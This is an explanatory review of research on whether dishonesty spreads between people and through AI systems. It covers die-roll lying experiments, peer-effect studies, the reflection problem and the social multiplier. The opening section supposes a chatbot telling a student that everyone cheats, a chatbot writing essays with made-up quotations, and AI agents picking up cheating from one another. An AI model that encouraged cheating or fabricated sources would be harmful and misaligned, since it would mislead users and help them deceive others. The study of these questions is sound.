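# Does dishonesty spread through AI-generated examples and advice?

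## What does it mean for dishonesty to spread?

Dishonesty spreads when one party's dishonest act causes another party to act dishonestly who otherwise would not have. Social scientists call this contagion, by analogy with disease. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* (Rauhut, 2013) recounts how seeing other people litter, steal or lie can lead onlookers to misbehave too. Most of that research concerns people influencing other people. AI systems add new routes, because a chatbot can recommend cheating, explain how to do it or do it for someone. In an experiment reported in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), advice to lie made people lie more, whether a person or an AI model had written it. AI agents are language models that act through tools, for example by writing and running code. They might also pick up cheating from one another, but that is a separate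 question that needs its own evidence.

Suppose a student sees a classmate read answers off a phone during an exam. The teacher never notices, and the classmate gets a high mark. That evening the student asks a chatbot whether to do the same. The chatbot replies that everyone does it, and the student cheats on the next exam.

The classmate gave an example of undetected cheating, which here means cheating that brings a gain and no penalty, whether or not bystanders know about it. The example was contagious if the student would have stayed honest without it, but not if the student had planned to cheat all along, or if the school left the exams unguarded and each of the two took the chance independently. An unguarded exam is a common shock, an outside influence that reaches many people at once and makes them behave alike without copying one another.

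The chatbot could have spread dishonesty only by encouraging the student to cheat, since it took no exam itself. Such advice counts as contagion if the student would have stayed honest after a neutral answer or a refusal. That is often hard to know, because people who ask whether to cheat are already thinking about it, and some want permission more than guidance.

If the exam had been a take-home essay, the student could have told the chatbot to write it. This is called delegation, where an AI system carries out the act instead of advising on it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that delegation can increase cheating. But the student decides to cheat before the chatbot does anything, so dishonesty hasn't spread from the chatbot to the student. It would spread if the student asked for an honest essay, saw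 that the chatbot had made up its quotations, and started making up quotations too.

Dishonesty can also spread through technique. A student may be willing to cheat but not know how to hide a phone as the classmate does. If the student learns this by watching the classmate cheat, and would otherwise have stayed honest, that is contagion, even though nobody's morals have changed. If the student would have cheated anyway with notes up a sleeve, only the method has spread. If the student learned the trick from a handbook for invigilators, the chain didn't start with a dishonest act. A chatbot's instructions count as spreading dishonesty under the same conditions as its advice.

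Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan drew up a similar list in their 2021 review, *Bad machines corrupt good morals*. An AI system can be a role model whose conduct people imitate, an adviser, a partner that joins in the wrongdoing for a shared benefit, or a delegate. A partner is a mixed case, as when a student and a chatbot write a fake essay together. The list has no separate role for supplying technique, since a machine in any of the four roles could do that. They judged AI to be a weaker influence than people as a role model and about an equal one as an adviser. They worried more about partners and delegates, which let people profit from wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves. Their evidence on role models was thin, because it came from studies of conformity to machines on questions with no moral content.

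### Cause and coincidence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. He might also jump because he and Joey both like thrills, which is why they became friends. Or both may be jumping because they are on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940. Restraining Joey would distinguish the first explanation from the other two, because it would make Ian less likely to jump only if Joey's example influenced him.

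Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, defines the same idea formally as the causal effect of one person's outcome on another person's later outcome. In the exam example, let Y(1) be what the student does next time if the classmate cheats now, and Y(0) what the student does if the classmate stays honest, coding cheating as 1 and honesty as 0. The contagion effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over many such students. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same student, so experimenters decide at random who sees an example. Researchers who can only observe a group face what economists call the reflection problem, the difficulty of telling whether the group's behavior influences its members or only reflects what they already do.

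By Ogburn's account, a student with five friends has no single Y(1), because the effect of one friend's cheating may depend on what the other four did.

### What an onlooker learns

The definition does not require the average to be positive. An example of cheating can also put people off cheating, and the theory of norms gives a reason. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do, and an injunctive norm is a belief about what most people approve of. People use descriptive norms as a shortcut: "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." Injunctive norms influence them through the prospect of other people's approval or disapproval. The two can conflict, as they do for a student who believes that most classmates cheat and that most of them disapprove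 of it.

Cialdini and colleagues tested their theory with litter. They put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital's parking garage and watched whether 139 returning visitors threw them on the ground. The experimenters had covered the garage in rubbish for some visitors and kept it clean for others. Some visitors also passed a stooge who dropped a handbill. In the dirty garage, 54% of those who saw this littered, compared with 32% of those who did not. In the clean garage, the figures were 6% and 14%. Neither difference was statistically significant alone, but the stooge's effect differed significantly between the dirty and clean garages. Simple imitation would have increased littering in both. Cialdini and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the stooge drew visitors' attention to the floor, where they could see whether most people littered. A second experiment,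 on a path in an amusement park, found a similar pattern: 18% littered when the path was clean, 10% when a single handbill lay on it, and about 40% when it had the most litter. The drop from 18% to 10% could again have been chance. Still, a lone cheat in an honest class may remind onlookers how honest everyone else is.

Unlike litter, most cheating goes unseen. Rauhut therefore emphasizes people's beliefs about it. People guess how much hidden cheating goes on and infer from that how acceptable cheating is. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz wrote of a "preventive effect of ignorance", by which underestimating how many others break a rule helps keep people following it. News of other people's cheating could then make someone more or less likely to cheat, depending on how much cheating they had assumed before.

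The student may have learned as many as five things from the classmate with the phone. The first is that cheating is common, which strengthens the descriptive norm. The second is that people approve of it, or at least that students sitting nearby didn't seem to mind. The third is that it goes unpunished, since the classmate faced no penalty, and this lesson concerns risk rather than norms. The fourth is how to cheat, in this case with a hidden phone. The fifth is an excuse for cheating, because a student who stays honest now loses ground to one who did not.

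The chatbot's answer, "Everyone does," suggests that cheating is common, without evidence the student can check, and offers an excuse, but it doesn't show what happens to people who try it. The excuse may matter a good deal. Leib and colleagues point to research in which people break rules for profit as long as they can justify it, and suggest that advice can serve as a welcome justification and let people share responsibility with the adviser. The right remedy depends on which of these influences is at work. If a school starts punishing phone use, it changes what students learn about the risk, but their beliefs about what everyone else does may not change.

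### Counting lies that nobody can see

To measure contagion, researchers have to count lies that people would rather hide. The standard tool is the die-roll task from *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008). At the end of unrelated experiments in Zurich, each participant received a six-sided die, and a screen explained that it would determine their extra payment for filling in a questionnaire. Participants rolled, memorised the first number, and could then roll as often as they liked, ostensibly to check that the die was fair. Finally, they had to type in the first number. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room, and because participants could roll again, the number showing on the die did not reveal their first roll.

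A single report of a 5 can't show that a participant lied, because one honest person in six would roll a 5. In a large group, however, honest reports would be spread about evenly, with about 16.7% on each number. Among 389 first-time participants, 35.0% reported a 5 and only 6.4% reported a 6, which earned nothing. Fair dice would have produced about 65 fives, but participants reported 136, so around 70 of those reports were false, give or take chance.

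A little algebra turns the excess into a share of liars. Let p be the share of people who report the top-paying number and L the share who are liars. Assume that every liar reports the top number whatever the die shows. Honest people make up 1 − L of the group and report the top number only when they roll it, one time in six. So

p = L + (1 − L)/6

and solving for L gives

L = (p − 1/6) × 6/5.

The subtraction removes the top reports that honest reporting would produce. Rauhut explains that the factor of 6/5 adds back the liars who happened to roll the top number and so didn't need to lie.

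Suppose 600 people play and 200 report the top number. Then p is 1/3, the excess over 1/6 is 1/6, and L is 1/5, or 120 people. Those 120 liars, plus the 80 honest players (a sixth of 480) who actually roll the top number, account for all 200 reports.

For the Zurich data the formula gives (35% − 17%) × 6/5, or about 22%. But its assumption fails there. Reports of 4, the second-best number, came to 27.2%, far above one in six, so many people must have lied without claiming the best number. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think these partial liars wanted to look honest. Suppose that half of the 120 liars in the invented group claim the second-best number unless they roll the best. Top reports drop from 200 to 150, and the formula returns 10%, although a fifth of the group is ready to lie, because it counts only the liars who always claim the best number. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also estimated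 the share of honest people. If nobody falsely claims the number that pays nothing, the 6.4% who reported it were all honest, and six times that figure, 39%, estimates the honest share. By these estimates, roughly four in ten participants were neither honest nor full liars.

Estimates from small groups are also unreliable because the number of top reports varies by chance. Sixty honest people will produce ten on average, but seven or thirteen would not be unusual. Studies of contagion compare a group that has seen an example or read some advice with a group that has not. Subtracting one group's share of top reports from the other's cancels the 1/6, so the difference in the share of full liars is 6/5 times the difference in top reports. If 30% report the top number in one group and 36% in the other, the share of full liars is 7.2 percentage points higher in the second group.

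The comparison group is necessary because people lie more the second time anyway. Of 111 people who took part twice in Zurich, 52% reported a 4 or a 5 the first time and 77% did the second time, although the experimenters had not shown them anyone else's reports. A researcher who compared only before and after could have mistaken that rise for contagion.

The task also leaves out some of what an onlooker might learn from an example. People can lie just by typing a different number, and nobody can catch them. If an example increases lying here, it probably does so by changing norms or providing excuses. In an exam hall, an onlooker could also learn how to cheat and how risky it is.

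### From dice to conduct elsewhere

People who cheat in such tasks tend to break rules elsewhere too, though the link is modest and studies have not always found it. Cohn and Maréchal (2015), in *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, asked 162 Swiss pupils aged 12 to 20 to toss ten coins in private and keep each one that landed heads. An honest pupil would get ten heads only about once in a thousand tries, so even an individual's score is informative. On average the pupils kept 62.8% of the coins. Their teachers rated how often each pupil disrupted class, skipped homework or was absent. Pupils who took all ten coins scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on this misbehaviour index than pupils who took five. In the raw data, the link with absence alone was too weak to rule out chance.

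Other studies that Cohn and Maréchal review had similar results. Government nurses in India who cheated more at dice turned up for work less often. Prisoners who claimed more from coin tosses had worse records of misconduct, and passengers without a valid ticket included more outright liars than those with one. Cohn and Maréchal note that nurses with an attendance problem and inmates of a maximum-security prison are unusual participants. Keller and Kiss (2024) list tax evasion as another correlate, but in their own two large surveys of the same Hungarian primary-school pupils, with real rewards at stake, they found no consistent link between dishonesty and any of eight characteristics. These included disruptive behaviour, which the Swiss teachers had also rated.

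Some of the disagreement may come from comparing unlike situations. Earlier researchers compared very different situations and found little consistency. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, Isabel Thielmann and co-authors measured dishonesty in three similarly structured situations and found that people who had lied before were likely to lie again. If Thielmann is right, results from the die-roll task should apply best to claims that pay the claimant and that nobody can check, such as hours worked at home, and less well to exams, where a teacher may notice cheating.

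## Do people cheat more after seeing others cheat and get away with it?

People often cheat more after seeing someone else get away with it, though less reliably than the best-known experiment suggests. In *Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009) planted an accomplice among their participants. The accomplice finished a task impossibly quickly and left with the maximum reward, so the participants could see that the accomplice had cheated and gone unpunished. They cheated more when the accomplice belonged to their own group and less when the accomplice was an outsider. People who cared only about the money and the risk of getting caught should have reacted the same way to both, since both showed equally well that cheating paid. Gino and colleagues therefore attribute the results to social norms. In a second experiment, the accomplice only asked a question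 about cheating, and the participants then cheated less, perhaps because the question reminded them that they would be acting dishonestly.

It is hard to know how reliable these results are. In 2023 critics alleged that several of Gino's other papers contained fabricated data, which Gino denies. Co-authors have since reported who collected and held the data for their joint work with her. According to Many Co-Authors' *Paper #135* (2023), neither Ayal nor Ariely ever had the raw data for this paper, and both answer "no" when asked whether data for reproducing the results are available, so nobody else can check them. Ayal says that Gino took part in the data collection, and Ariely does not know whether she did. None of this shows that anything is wrong with the paper, and as of March 2026 its PubMed record carried no retraction notice.

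Ayal argues in a message on Many Co-Authors that other researchers have found the same pattern. The closest match is a 2022 study by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall. Seeing a member of their own group behave immorally led people to do so too, unless the behaviour was too extreme, while seeing an outsider do it made them behave better. Ayal's other two examples match less closely. Aksoy and Palma (2019) varied who could see the participants, rather than whom the participants saw. In the littering experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, the drop in littering in the clean garage could have been due to chance. The evidence that cheating is contagious therefore has to come from other experiments.

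### Learning what others reported

Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, had 466 people roll a die twice in private and report each number for money. Between rolls, some participants learned about lying among others, and they lied more on the second roll than a control group that did not. Nobody could identify or punish a liar, so norms or excuses probably explain the increase.

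Rauhut ran a follow-up with more throws that also measured people's beliefs about what others had reported. The participants were 240 students in Zurich, in groups of ten. In each round, they rolled a die twelve times in private and reported every roll, and the computer randomly picked one report to pay out. They played one practice round and four paid rounds. Rauhut randomly assigned 80 people to each of three versions. In the feedback version, people guessed how often the nine others had reported each payoff, earned money for good guesses, and then saw how often the others had actually reported each one. In the second version, they guessed but never saw the counts. In the third, they did neither.

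People lied a good deal in all three. Honest reports would have averaged 2.50 francs and included two fives per round, but participants' reports averaged about 3.30 francs and included more than four fives. Seeing the counts made little difference overall. People who saw them claimed 0.10 to 0.14 francs more on average than those who didn't and reported 0.1 to 0.4 more fives per round. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

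The results looked different when Rauhut separated people who underestimated their group's claims from people who overestimated them. Among underestimators, 25.6% of those with feedback were liars, compared with 12.7% of those without. Among overestimators, the figures were 21.8% and 56.3%. Taken at face value, learning what others had actually claimed increased lying among underestimators and reduced it among overestimators, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

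A norm can lose support when people learn how often others break it, as Popitz's "preventive effect of ignorance" implies. Rauhut's example is the Kinsey report, which changed sexual behaviour by revealing how people already behaved. Publicity can also strengthen a norm if it brings punishment and stigma, as happened when the public learned of child abuse by Catholic priests. At the start of Rauhut's experiment, a little over 70% of participants underestimated their group's average claims, so there was more dishonesty than most of them expected.

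The split between underestimators and overestimators is less solid than it looks, though, because only the feedback was assigned at random. Rauhut classified people each round by comparing their latest guess with what their group actually reported, and analysed rounds two to four. By then, people with feedback had seen the true counts and could adjust their guesses. People without feedback seem to have guessed from their own conduct, so the heavy liars among them ended up as overestimators. With feedback, whether someone guessed slightly too high or too low probably had less to do with their own honesty.

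A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Among 100 people without feedback, 80 are underestimators and 20 are overestimators, which is close to the proportions Rauhut observed. At Rauhut's rates of 13% and 56%, about 10 of the underestimators and 11 of the overestimators are liars, or 21 in all. If feedback changed everyone's guesses but nobody's behaviour, and liars ended up spread evenly between the two groups, about 21% of each group would be liars. Lying would appear to have risen among underestimators and fallen sharply among overestimators. The real rates with feedback are not far from 21%, at 25.6% for underestimators and 21.8% for overestimators.

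Rauhut acknowledges that the groups were not random but doubts that anything else could fully explain such a large difference. Sorting everyone by the guess they made before any feedback would be a fairer test. The random assignment supports only the overall comparison, which showed a small and uncertain rise.

There is also direct evidence that people's own lying affects how they see others. In an experiment from *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, 100 participants played for £5 a trial in one block and for a penny in another. When the stakes were higher, they lied more and became more suspicious of other players, even though those players lied about a quarter of the time in both blocks. People who want to lie may also have a motive to believe that everybody does. In *It's Not A Lie If You Believe It*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Sonderegger (2019) examine whether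 people distort their beliefs about others in a self-serving way before a dice task.

Rauhut thought it impossible to assign beliefs from outside, but Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016) came close in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*. They asked people to read about a possible experiment and imagine two outcomes, which differed between groups. This moved people's guesses about how others would report by more than 20 percentage points, but it did not move their own reports. If anything, people who expected more high reports from others made slightly fewer themselves. Abeler and colleagues conclude that theories in which people simply want to behave like others can't explain lying in these tasks. But the participants only imagined outcomes and didn't see anyone cheat, so they may not have felt that they knew how others would report. The result is stronger evidence against beliefs alone causing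 lying than against the influence of a real example.

### Seeing one person cheat

Real examples can have much larger effects. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (Goerg, Himmler and König, 2024) describes a Berlin laboratory experiment in which people saw six dice on a screen, one of them marked. They were told to report the number on the marked die, but were paid in euros whatever number they reported. Before taking part, observers saw an earlier participant's marked die and reported number, so they knew for certain whether that person had lied. Of those who saw an honest report, 64% lied, compared with 84% of those who saw a lie. In a later experiment by the same researchers, the figures were 40% and 67%.

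Everyone in these experiments saw either a good example or a bad one, so the gap of 20 to 27 points could arise because bad examples increase cheating, because good examples reduce it, or both.

Outside a laboratory, people seldom get such clear proof that others have cheated. *Peer Effects in Unethical Behavior* (Pascual-Ezama, Dunfield et al., 2015) tested whether suspecting it is enough to make people cheat. The researchers paid students in Madrid for each page of word-search puzzles and promised to announce the most efficient students in class. In one condition, students dropped their unnamed notebooks on a pile and then stated how many pages they had finished. The researchers could identify each student's notebook because it had twelve pages, while those already on the pile had eleven. Students working alone overclaimed by an average of 4.20 pages, compared with 2.23 for those working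 in a room with classmates, presumably because the latter worried about their reputation.

The researchers then secretly told one classmate to hand in their work after ten minutes, and overclaiming rose to 3.17 pages. When three classmates finished early, it reached 4.09 pages, about the same as for students working alone.

Pascual-Ezama and colleagues conclude that suspecting a single person is not enough to make people cheat more. But the rise from 2.23 to 3.17 pages is more than 40%, and the share of completely honest students fell from 26% to 12%. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish this from chance, but that doesn't show that suspicion has no effect. The groups being compared also came from separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned between them. Some of the extra cheating may have come from the pressure of competition,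 since a classmate who finishes early is also a rival for the prize. When the researchers supervised the work closely and nobody could cheat, three early finishers led students to complete fewer pages and make mistakes.

### From one kind of cheating to another

Goerg and colleagues also tested whether seeing one kind of dishonesty encourages another. After observing the dice task, some people had to say which side of a screen had more dots, and could sometimes earn more by giving the wrong answer. In those cases, they gave the wrong answer 52% of the time after an honest example and 72% after a dishonest one. Other observers had to walk a figure past red lights and lost money for every second they waited. They crossed on red 55% of the time after an honest example and 61% after a dishonest one, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate group of people rated the dots rule as closer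 to the dice rule than the lights rule was. Seeing someone lie seems to encourage other lies more than it encourages crossing on red.

But seeing a dishonest example did make observers more likely to cross on red if they first had a chance to lie about the die themselves. Those who had seen one crossed on red 79% of the time, compared with 61% for the rest. When the computer forced observers to report the die honestly, both groups crossed on red 71% of the time. Preventing the first lie therefore removed the effect of the example but did not reduce crossing on red overall.

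Goerg and colleagues then hired 99 people to catalogue books for a university library, without telling them it was an experiment. For the first 25 minutes, about half of them extracted details from texts about celebrities' tax evasion, while the others worked on neutral material. Twenty pens stood in a bin on the desk. Fourteen of the 49 workers who had read about tax evasion took at least one, compared with one of the other 50. Both groups catalogued about the same number of books. Because the comparison group saw neutral material, this experiment does show that bad examples make people more dishonest, although only 15 people took pens.

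Learning how others behaved may affect men and women differently. In *How Does Unethical Behavior Spread?*, Böhm, Goerg and Wasserka-Zhurakhovska (2023) asked 1,351 people online to report a die roll, after showing some of them how honest or dishonest others had been in the dots task. Women lied more when they saw more dishonesty. Men did not respond significantly to what they saw, but they lied more if the researchers had merely asked them to guess how others had behaved. Yet both sexes changed their beliefs about others in the same way. The effect of guessing on men is the opposite of the result in Gino's second experiment, in which raising the subject of cheating reduced it.

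### When cheating may bring a fine

In most of these tasks cheats face no risk, so people can't learn from an example that cheating is safe. *The Contagion of Unethical Behavior and Social Learning* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that added a risk. It put 162 students in Zhejiang into groups of nine. One member of each group earned money by doing sums, and the other eight decided in turn whether to take some of it. Half the time, at random, anyone who took money would later have to pay a fine. The eight did not know whether fines would apply, but each had a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could see what those before them had done.

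Suppose the first two people take the money, presumably because their hints indicated it was safe, and the third gets a hint that there is a fine. That hint cancels one of the two reassuring hints, and the other leaves a 70% chance that there is no fine. Because the fine was twice the amount taken, taking the money pays on average whenever the chance of no fine is above two thirds. The third person should then take the money despite the warning, and so should everyone after that, regardless of their own hints.

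In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, when most earlier players had taken money, 64.14% of people whose own hint pointed against taking it took it too. In a version where nobody could see what others had done, the figure was 44.37%. Everyone played that version first, so some of the difference could come from practice. When the researchers made the fine rise with the number of earlier takers, the figure fell to 26.04%. They meant the rising fine to cancel out what people learned from others, but it probably also deterred people directly. None of the takers had seen anyone escape a fine in that round. They inferred from other people's willingness to steal that stealing was safe.

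### Partners and excuses

Having a dishonest partner may influence whether people cheat less than having a good excuse does. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) told 144 people in Hungary, mostly students, that they were playing with someone at another university. The partner was actually a computer program, which reported a die roll first. Both players could win money only if the participant then reported the same number, so the participant could lie to benefit them both. Some participants had a partner whose rolls were suspiciously high. Independently of that, half of all participants knew that a win would also bring a donation to a charity of their choice, at no cost to themselves.

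An honest player would match the partner about 3.3 times in 20 rounds. Without a charity, the median was three matches, whether the partner seemed honest or not. When a charity was involved, the median was four with an honest partner and five with a dishonest one. Only the charity had a statistically significant effect. Mokos and colleagues fixed their sample size and main tests in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as chance. But they point out that the stakes were low and that 20 rounds may have been too few for participants to notice that the partner was cheating. A run of high rolls is much weaker evidence of cheating than the proof Goerg's observers had.

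By contrast, *Collaborative Dishonesty A Meta-Analytic Review* (2021), which combines 123 estimates from 10,923 participants in studies of pairs and groups, found that people in repeated games lied more when their partners did. But real partners react to each other and share the same situation, so this pattern can't show who influenced whom. Using a computer partner has an advantage here because its rolls did not depend on what the participant did.

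### Are bad examples more contagious than good ones?

Several researchers think people do. Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, gave 32 people in a brain scanner repeated chances to misreport a die roll for money. The participants first made 50 choices without any information about others. Then they alternated between making their own choices and predicting, with feedback, whether members of another group had cheated. Each participant encountered two simulated groups, one mostly dishonest and one mostly honest, in random order. Participants cheated 55.3% of the time at the start and 69.6% with the dishonest group. The honest group did not reduce cheating below the starting rate; participants cheated 60% of the time with that group.

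However, the choices without a group always came first, and people often cheat more as they go on, as repeat participants did in the original Zurich study. If cheating in the scanner would have risen to 65% without any group's influence, then the dishonest group raised it by about five points and the honest group lowered it by five, so the two groups had equally strong effects. A later block of choices without a group would have shown whether cheating rose over time by itself.

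*On Peer Effects* (Dimant, 2015) compared good and bad examples more directly, though in a game about generosity rather than lying. Participants could give money to a charity or take money from it, then revise their decision after seeing what someone else had done. Bad examples were more contagious than good ones, but following them was also in participants' financial interest.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people follow others in stealing because they feel less responsible when someone else has gone first. In their experiment, people gave others' choices more weight than their own hints, whereas in similar investment games they usually do the opposite. But the comparison is between stealing and neutral decisions, so it does not show what effect a good example would have had.

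A simpler explanation is that people may already expect others to be fairly honest, so honest examples tell them little. Abeler and colleagues combined 72 studies with more than 32,000 participants and found that people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying as much as possible. If this explanation is right, honest examples should work better among people who expect others to be dishonest. Rauhut's overestimators seemed to fit this pattern, but the sorting problem makes them weak evidence. It is plausible that dishonest examples spread more readily than honest ones, but these experiments do not establish it.

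### When the effect appears, vanishes or reverses

The effect is clearest when people know for certain that someone cheated and then face a similar choice. Vague suspicion or a run of high rolls has produced smaller effects that could be due to chance. Telling people how a whole group reported has given mixed results, even in the two closely related experiments of Diekmann and Rauhut. It may matter that people who see a list of reports have to work out how much lying it reflects.

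Who the cheat is probably matters as well. Dimant measured how close participants were by comparing how they responded to personal statements from a dating website. Seeing another person's choice changed behaviour only when participants had learned that they had a good deal in common with that person. This fits the idea that people follow their own group, but it does not show that seeing an outsider cheat puts people off cheating. The main support for that is still Gino's experiment and the 2022 study that Ayal cites. Correcting people's beliefs might also reduce cheating if they had thought others were worse than they are.

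Some people follow a rule whatever others do, which limits how far a bad example can spread. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports online experiments with 14,034 participants. Most of the experiments used a simulated red light. In the basic version, between 55% and 70% of people waited for green, although they were alone and anonymous and waiting cost them about half their money. People broke the rule more often after seeing others break it, but rule-breaking remained moderate.

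None of these experiments compared cheats who got away with it to cheats who got caught, so they can't show how much impunity matters. It does not seem to be essential, since the library workers took pens after reading about celebrities whose tax affairs had ended up in the newspapers.

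## How do field studies tell contagion from mere resemblance?

Students who think their classmates cheat tend to cheat more themselves. Zhao, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture*, combined 43 results covering 24,181 students. They found an average correlation of 0.37 between students' own cheating and how much they thought their peers cheated, so either one accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other (0.37 squared). Of the factors in earlier reviews, only a readiness to make excuses, psychopathy and impulsiveness had a stronger link with academic cheating, and age and gender had much weaker ones.

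The individual survey results vary more than this average suggests. Zhao and colleagues began with 79 results and dropped 36 for lying too far from the average. Keeping all 79 barely changes the average, which becomes 0.40, but the full set includes a correlation of −0.10 in one survey of American students and 0.79 in another.

Such a correlation could arise without contagion. Students who cheat may be friends because they are alike, or friends may both cheat because their surroundings make it easy, as when they share a careless invigilator. The same students also reported their own cheating and judged their peers, so they may have assumed that others behave as they do. Zhao and colleagues point out that cheats may be better at noticing cheating, or may want to believe that it is normal. The experiment in which players lied more and grew more suspicious when more money was at stake suggests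 that people do judge others by their own conduct.

Researchers can rule out projection by finding out what the peers did instead of asking students to guess. Friendship and shared surroundings are harder to rule out. Another difficulty is that students and their peers influence each other.

### Endogenous, contextual and correlated effects

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, distinguished three reasons why members of a group may behave alike. In an endogenous effect, people respond to how common a behaviour is in their group, as when students cheat because their classmates are cheating. In a contextual effect, people respond to the traits or pasts of those around them. For example, students may pick up a relaxed attitude to cheating from classmates who cheated at school, and cheat even if those classmates have since become honest. In a correlated effect, members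 behave alike without influencing each other, because similar people joined the group or because they all face the same conditions. Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008), in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, give the example of students who join a fraternity because it has a large collection of old exams.

Endogenous and contextual effects are both peer effects, but contagion in the strict sense is endogenous, because it starts with a dishonest act and not with a trait. Economists usually put all three into one equation, the linear-in-means model. It takes its name from the assumption that a person's behaviour rises in a straight line with the averages, or means, of the group:

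y = a + bY + cx + dX + u + e

Small letters describe one student and capitals describe the group's average, so y is how much the student cheats and Y is how much the group cheats. The trait x could be whether the student cheated at high school, in which case X is the share of the group who did. The endogenous effect is b, the effect of the student's own past is c, and the contextual effect of everyone else's past is d. Correlated effects are in u, which covers whatever the whole group shares, such as the careless invigilator. The term e covers whatever is peculiar to the student, and a is a constant.

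### The reflection problem

A researcher with data on y, Y, x and X cannot simply have a computer find b, because Y is the average of the students' own behaviour and changes whenever their behaviour does. If the researcher fits a line that predicts each student's cheating from the group's average alone, the slope is exactly 1 in any data set. When one group's average is ten points higher than another's, its members cheat ten points more on average, even if they have never met.

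Adding the other terms does not solve this. Averaging the equation over a large group makes the individual quirks in e cancel out and leaves

Y = a + bY + cX + dX + u

which rearranges to

Y = (a + (c + d)X + u) / (1 − b).

So once a researcher knows X and u, Y adds nothing new. Substituting it into the original equation gives

y = (a + u)/(1 − b) + cx + [(bc + d)/(1 − b)]X + e.

We can estimate only two slopes from the data, one on the student's own past and one on the group's past, but the equation has three unknown effects, b, c and d. Suppose both slopes are 0.2. Then c is 0.2, but b and d could still take different values. If b is 0.5 and d is zero, students copy what their classmates do now. If b is zero and d is 0.2, students are affected by their classmates' pasts but not by what their classmates do now. Both versions give a second slope of 0.2 and predict exactly the same answers,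 so a bigger survey would not help to tell them apart.

Even the second slope is trustworthy only if u is unrelated to X. If colleges with careless invigilators attract students who have cheated before, the slope combines the effects of invigilators and classmates. Manski also showed that researchers can infer nothing about contagion unless they know beforehand who belongs to whose group.

It can help to know in detail who knows whom. *Linear Social Interactions Models* (Blume, Brock and colleagues, 2013) analyses how much researchers can learn from different amounts of this information. Suppose Ann knows Ben, and Ben knows Cal, but Ann and Cal have never met. Any effect of Cal's past on Ann must come through what Ben does, so researchers can use it to identify the endogenous effect. This assumes that Ann and Cal share no surroundings and that Ben didn't choose both as friends for their views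 on cheating.

### The social multiplier

The distinction matters because only the endogenous effect builds on itself. If a few students stop cheating, their classmates may cheat less, which in turn influences others, including the students who stopped first. A contextual effect ends after one step because it doesn't change anyone's past.

Suppose a new honour pledge would by itself cut cheating by 4 percentage points, and b is 0.5. Once the group cheats 4 points less, its members respond by cutting their cheating by another 2 points, then by another 1 in response to that, and so on. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, which adds up to 8. In general, a direct change of size D grows to

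D + bD + b²D + … = D/(1 − b)

as long as b is below 1. Dividing by D gives the social multiplier, 1/(1 − b), which is the ratio of the total change to the change that would occur if members did not influence one another.

The multiplier is very sensitive to b when b is high. It is 1.25 when b is 0.2 and 2 when b is 0.5, but it reaches 4 when b is 0.75 and 10 when b is 0.9.

The number b is also roughly how many further cheats one extra cheat produces. In a group of 100, one extra cheat raises the group's average by one percentage point. That raises everyone else's chance of cheating by b percentage points, which adds up to about b more cheats across the group.

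### Cadets at the US military academies

Carrell and colleagues tried to separate contagion from resemblance by using data on whether cadets had cheated in high school. Malmstrom had mailed more than 4,900 anonymous questionnaires to graduates of the army, navy and air force academies, and 2,060 people from the classes of 1959 to 2002 returned completed ones. Of these, 16.7% admitted to cheating at the academy and 52.6% to cheating in high school. Carrell and colleagues grouped the graduates by academy and four-year graduation period into 33 cohorts. The share who had cheated in high school ranged from about a quarter to almost three quarters across cohorts.

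The study relies on these differences between cohorts. Cadets can hardly have influenced what their future classmates did at high school, so the classmates' high-school records cannot reflect the cadets' own conduct. Carrell and colleagues first used those records to predict how much each cohort would cheat at the academy. They then tested whether cadets cheated more when the prediction for their classmates was higher, allowing for each cadet's own high-school record. The estimate of b was 0.61 with controls for the graduation period and for steady trends at each academy, and 0.75 without them. One more cheat at an academy therefore led to 0.61 to 0.75 further cheats. Under the formula, these figures give multipliers of 2.57 and 3.93, or roughly three.

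Carrell and colleagues' multiplier of about three implies that one extra cheat eventually leads to about two new ones. They write that it "creates" about three, but that total includes the original extra cheat.

To estimate b from the classmates' high-school cheating, Carrell and colleagues had to assume that it affects a cadet only through cheating at the academy, which means setting d to zero in the equation. The regression with the full controls gave a slope of 0.128 on a cadet's own high-school cheating and 0.199 on that of the cohort. With d at zero, the second slope must equal 0.128b/(1 − b), so b is 0.61, the same as their estimate. If b is zero, then d is 0.199 and the multiplier is 1. The data fit both versions equally well. Carrell and colleagues say that they cannot tell the two apart and that the truth is probably a mixture. They describe the multiplier as a long-run upper bound.

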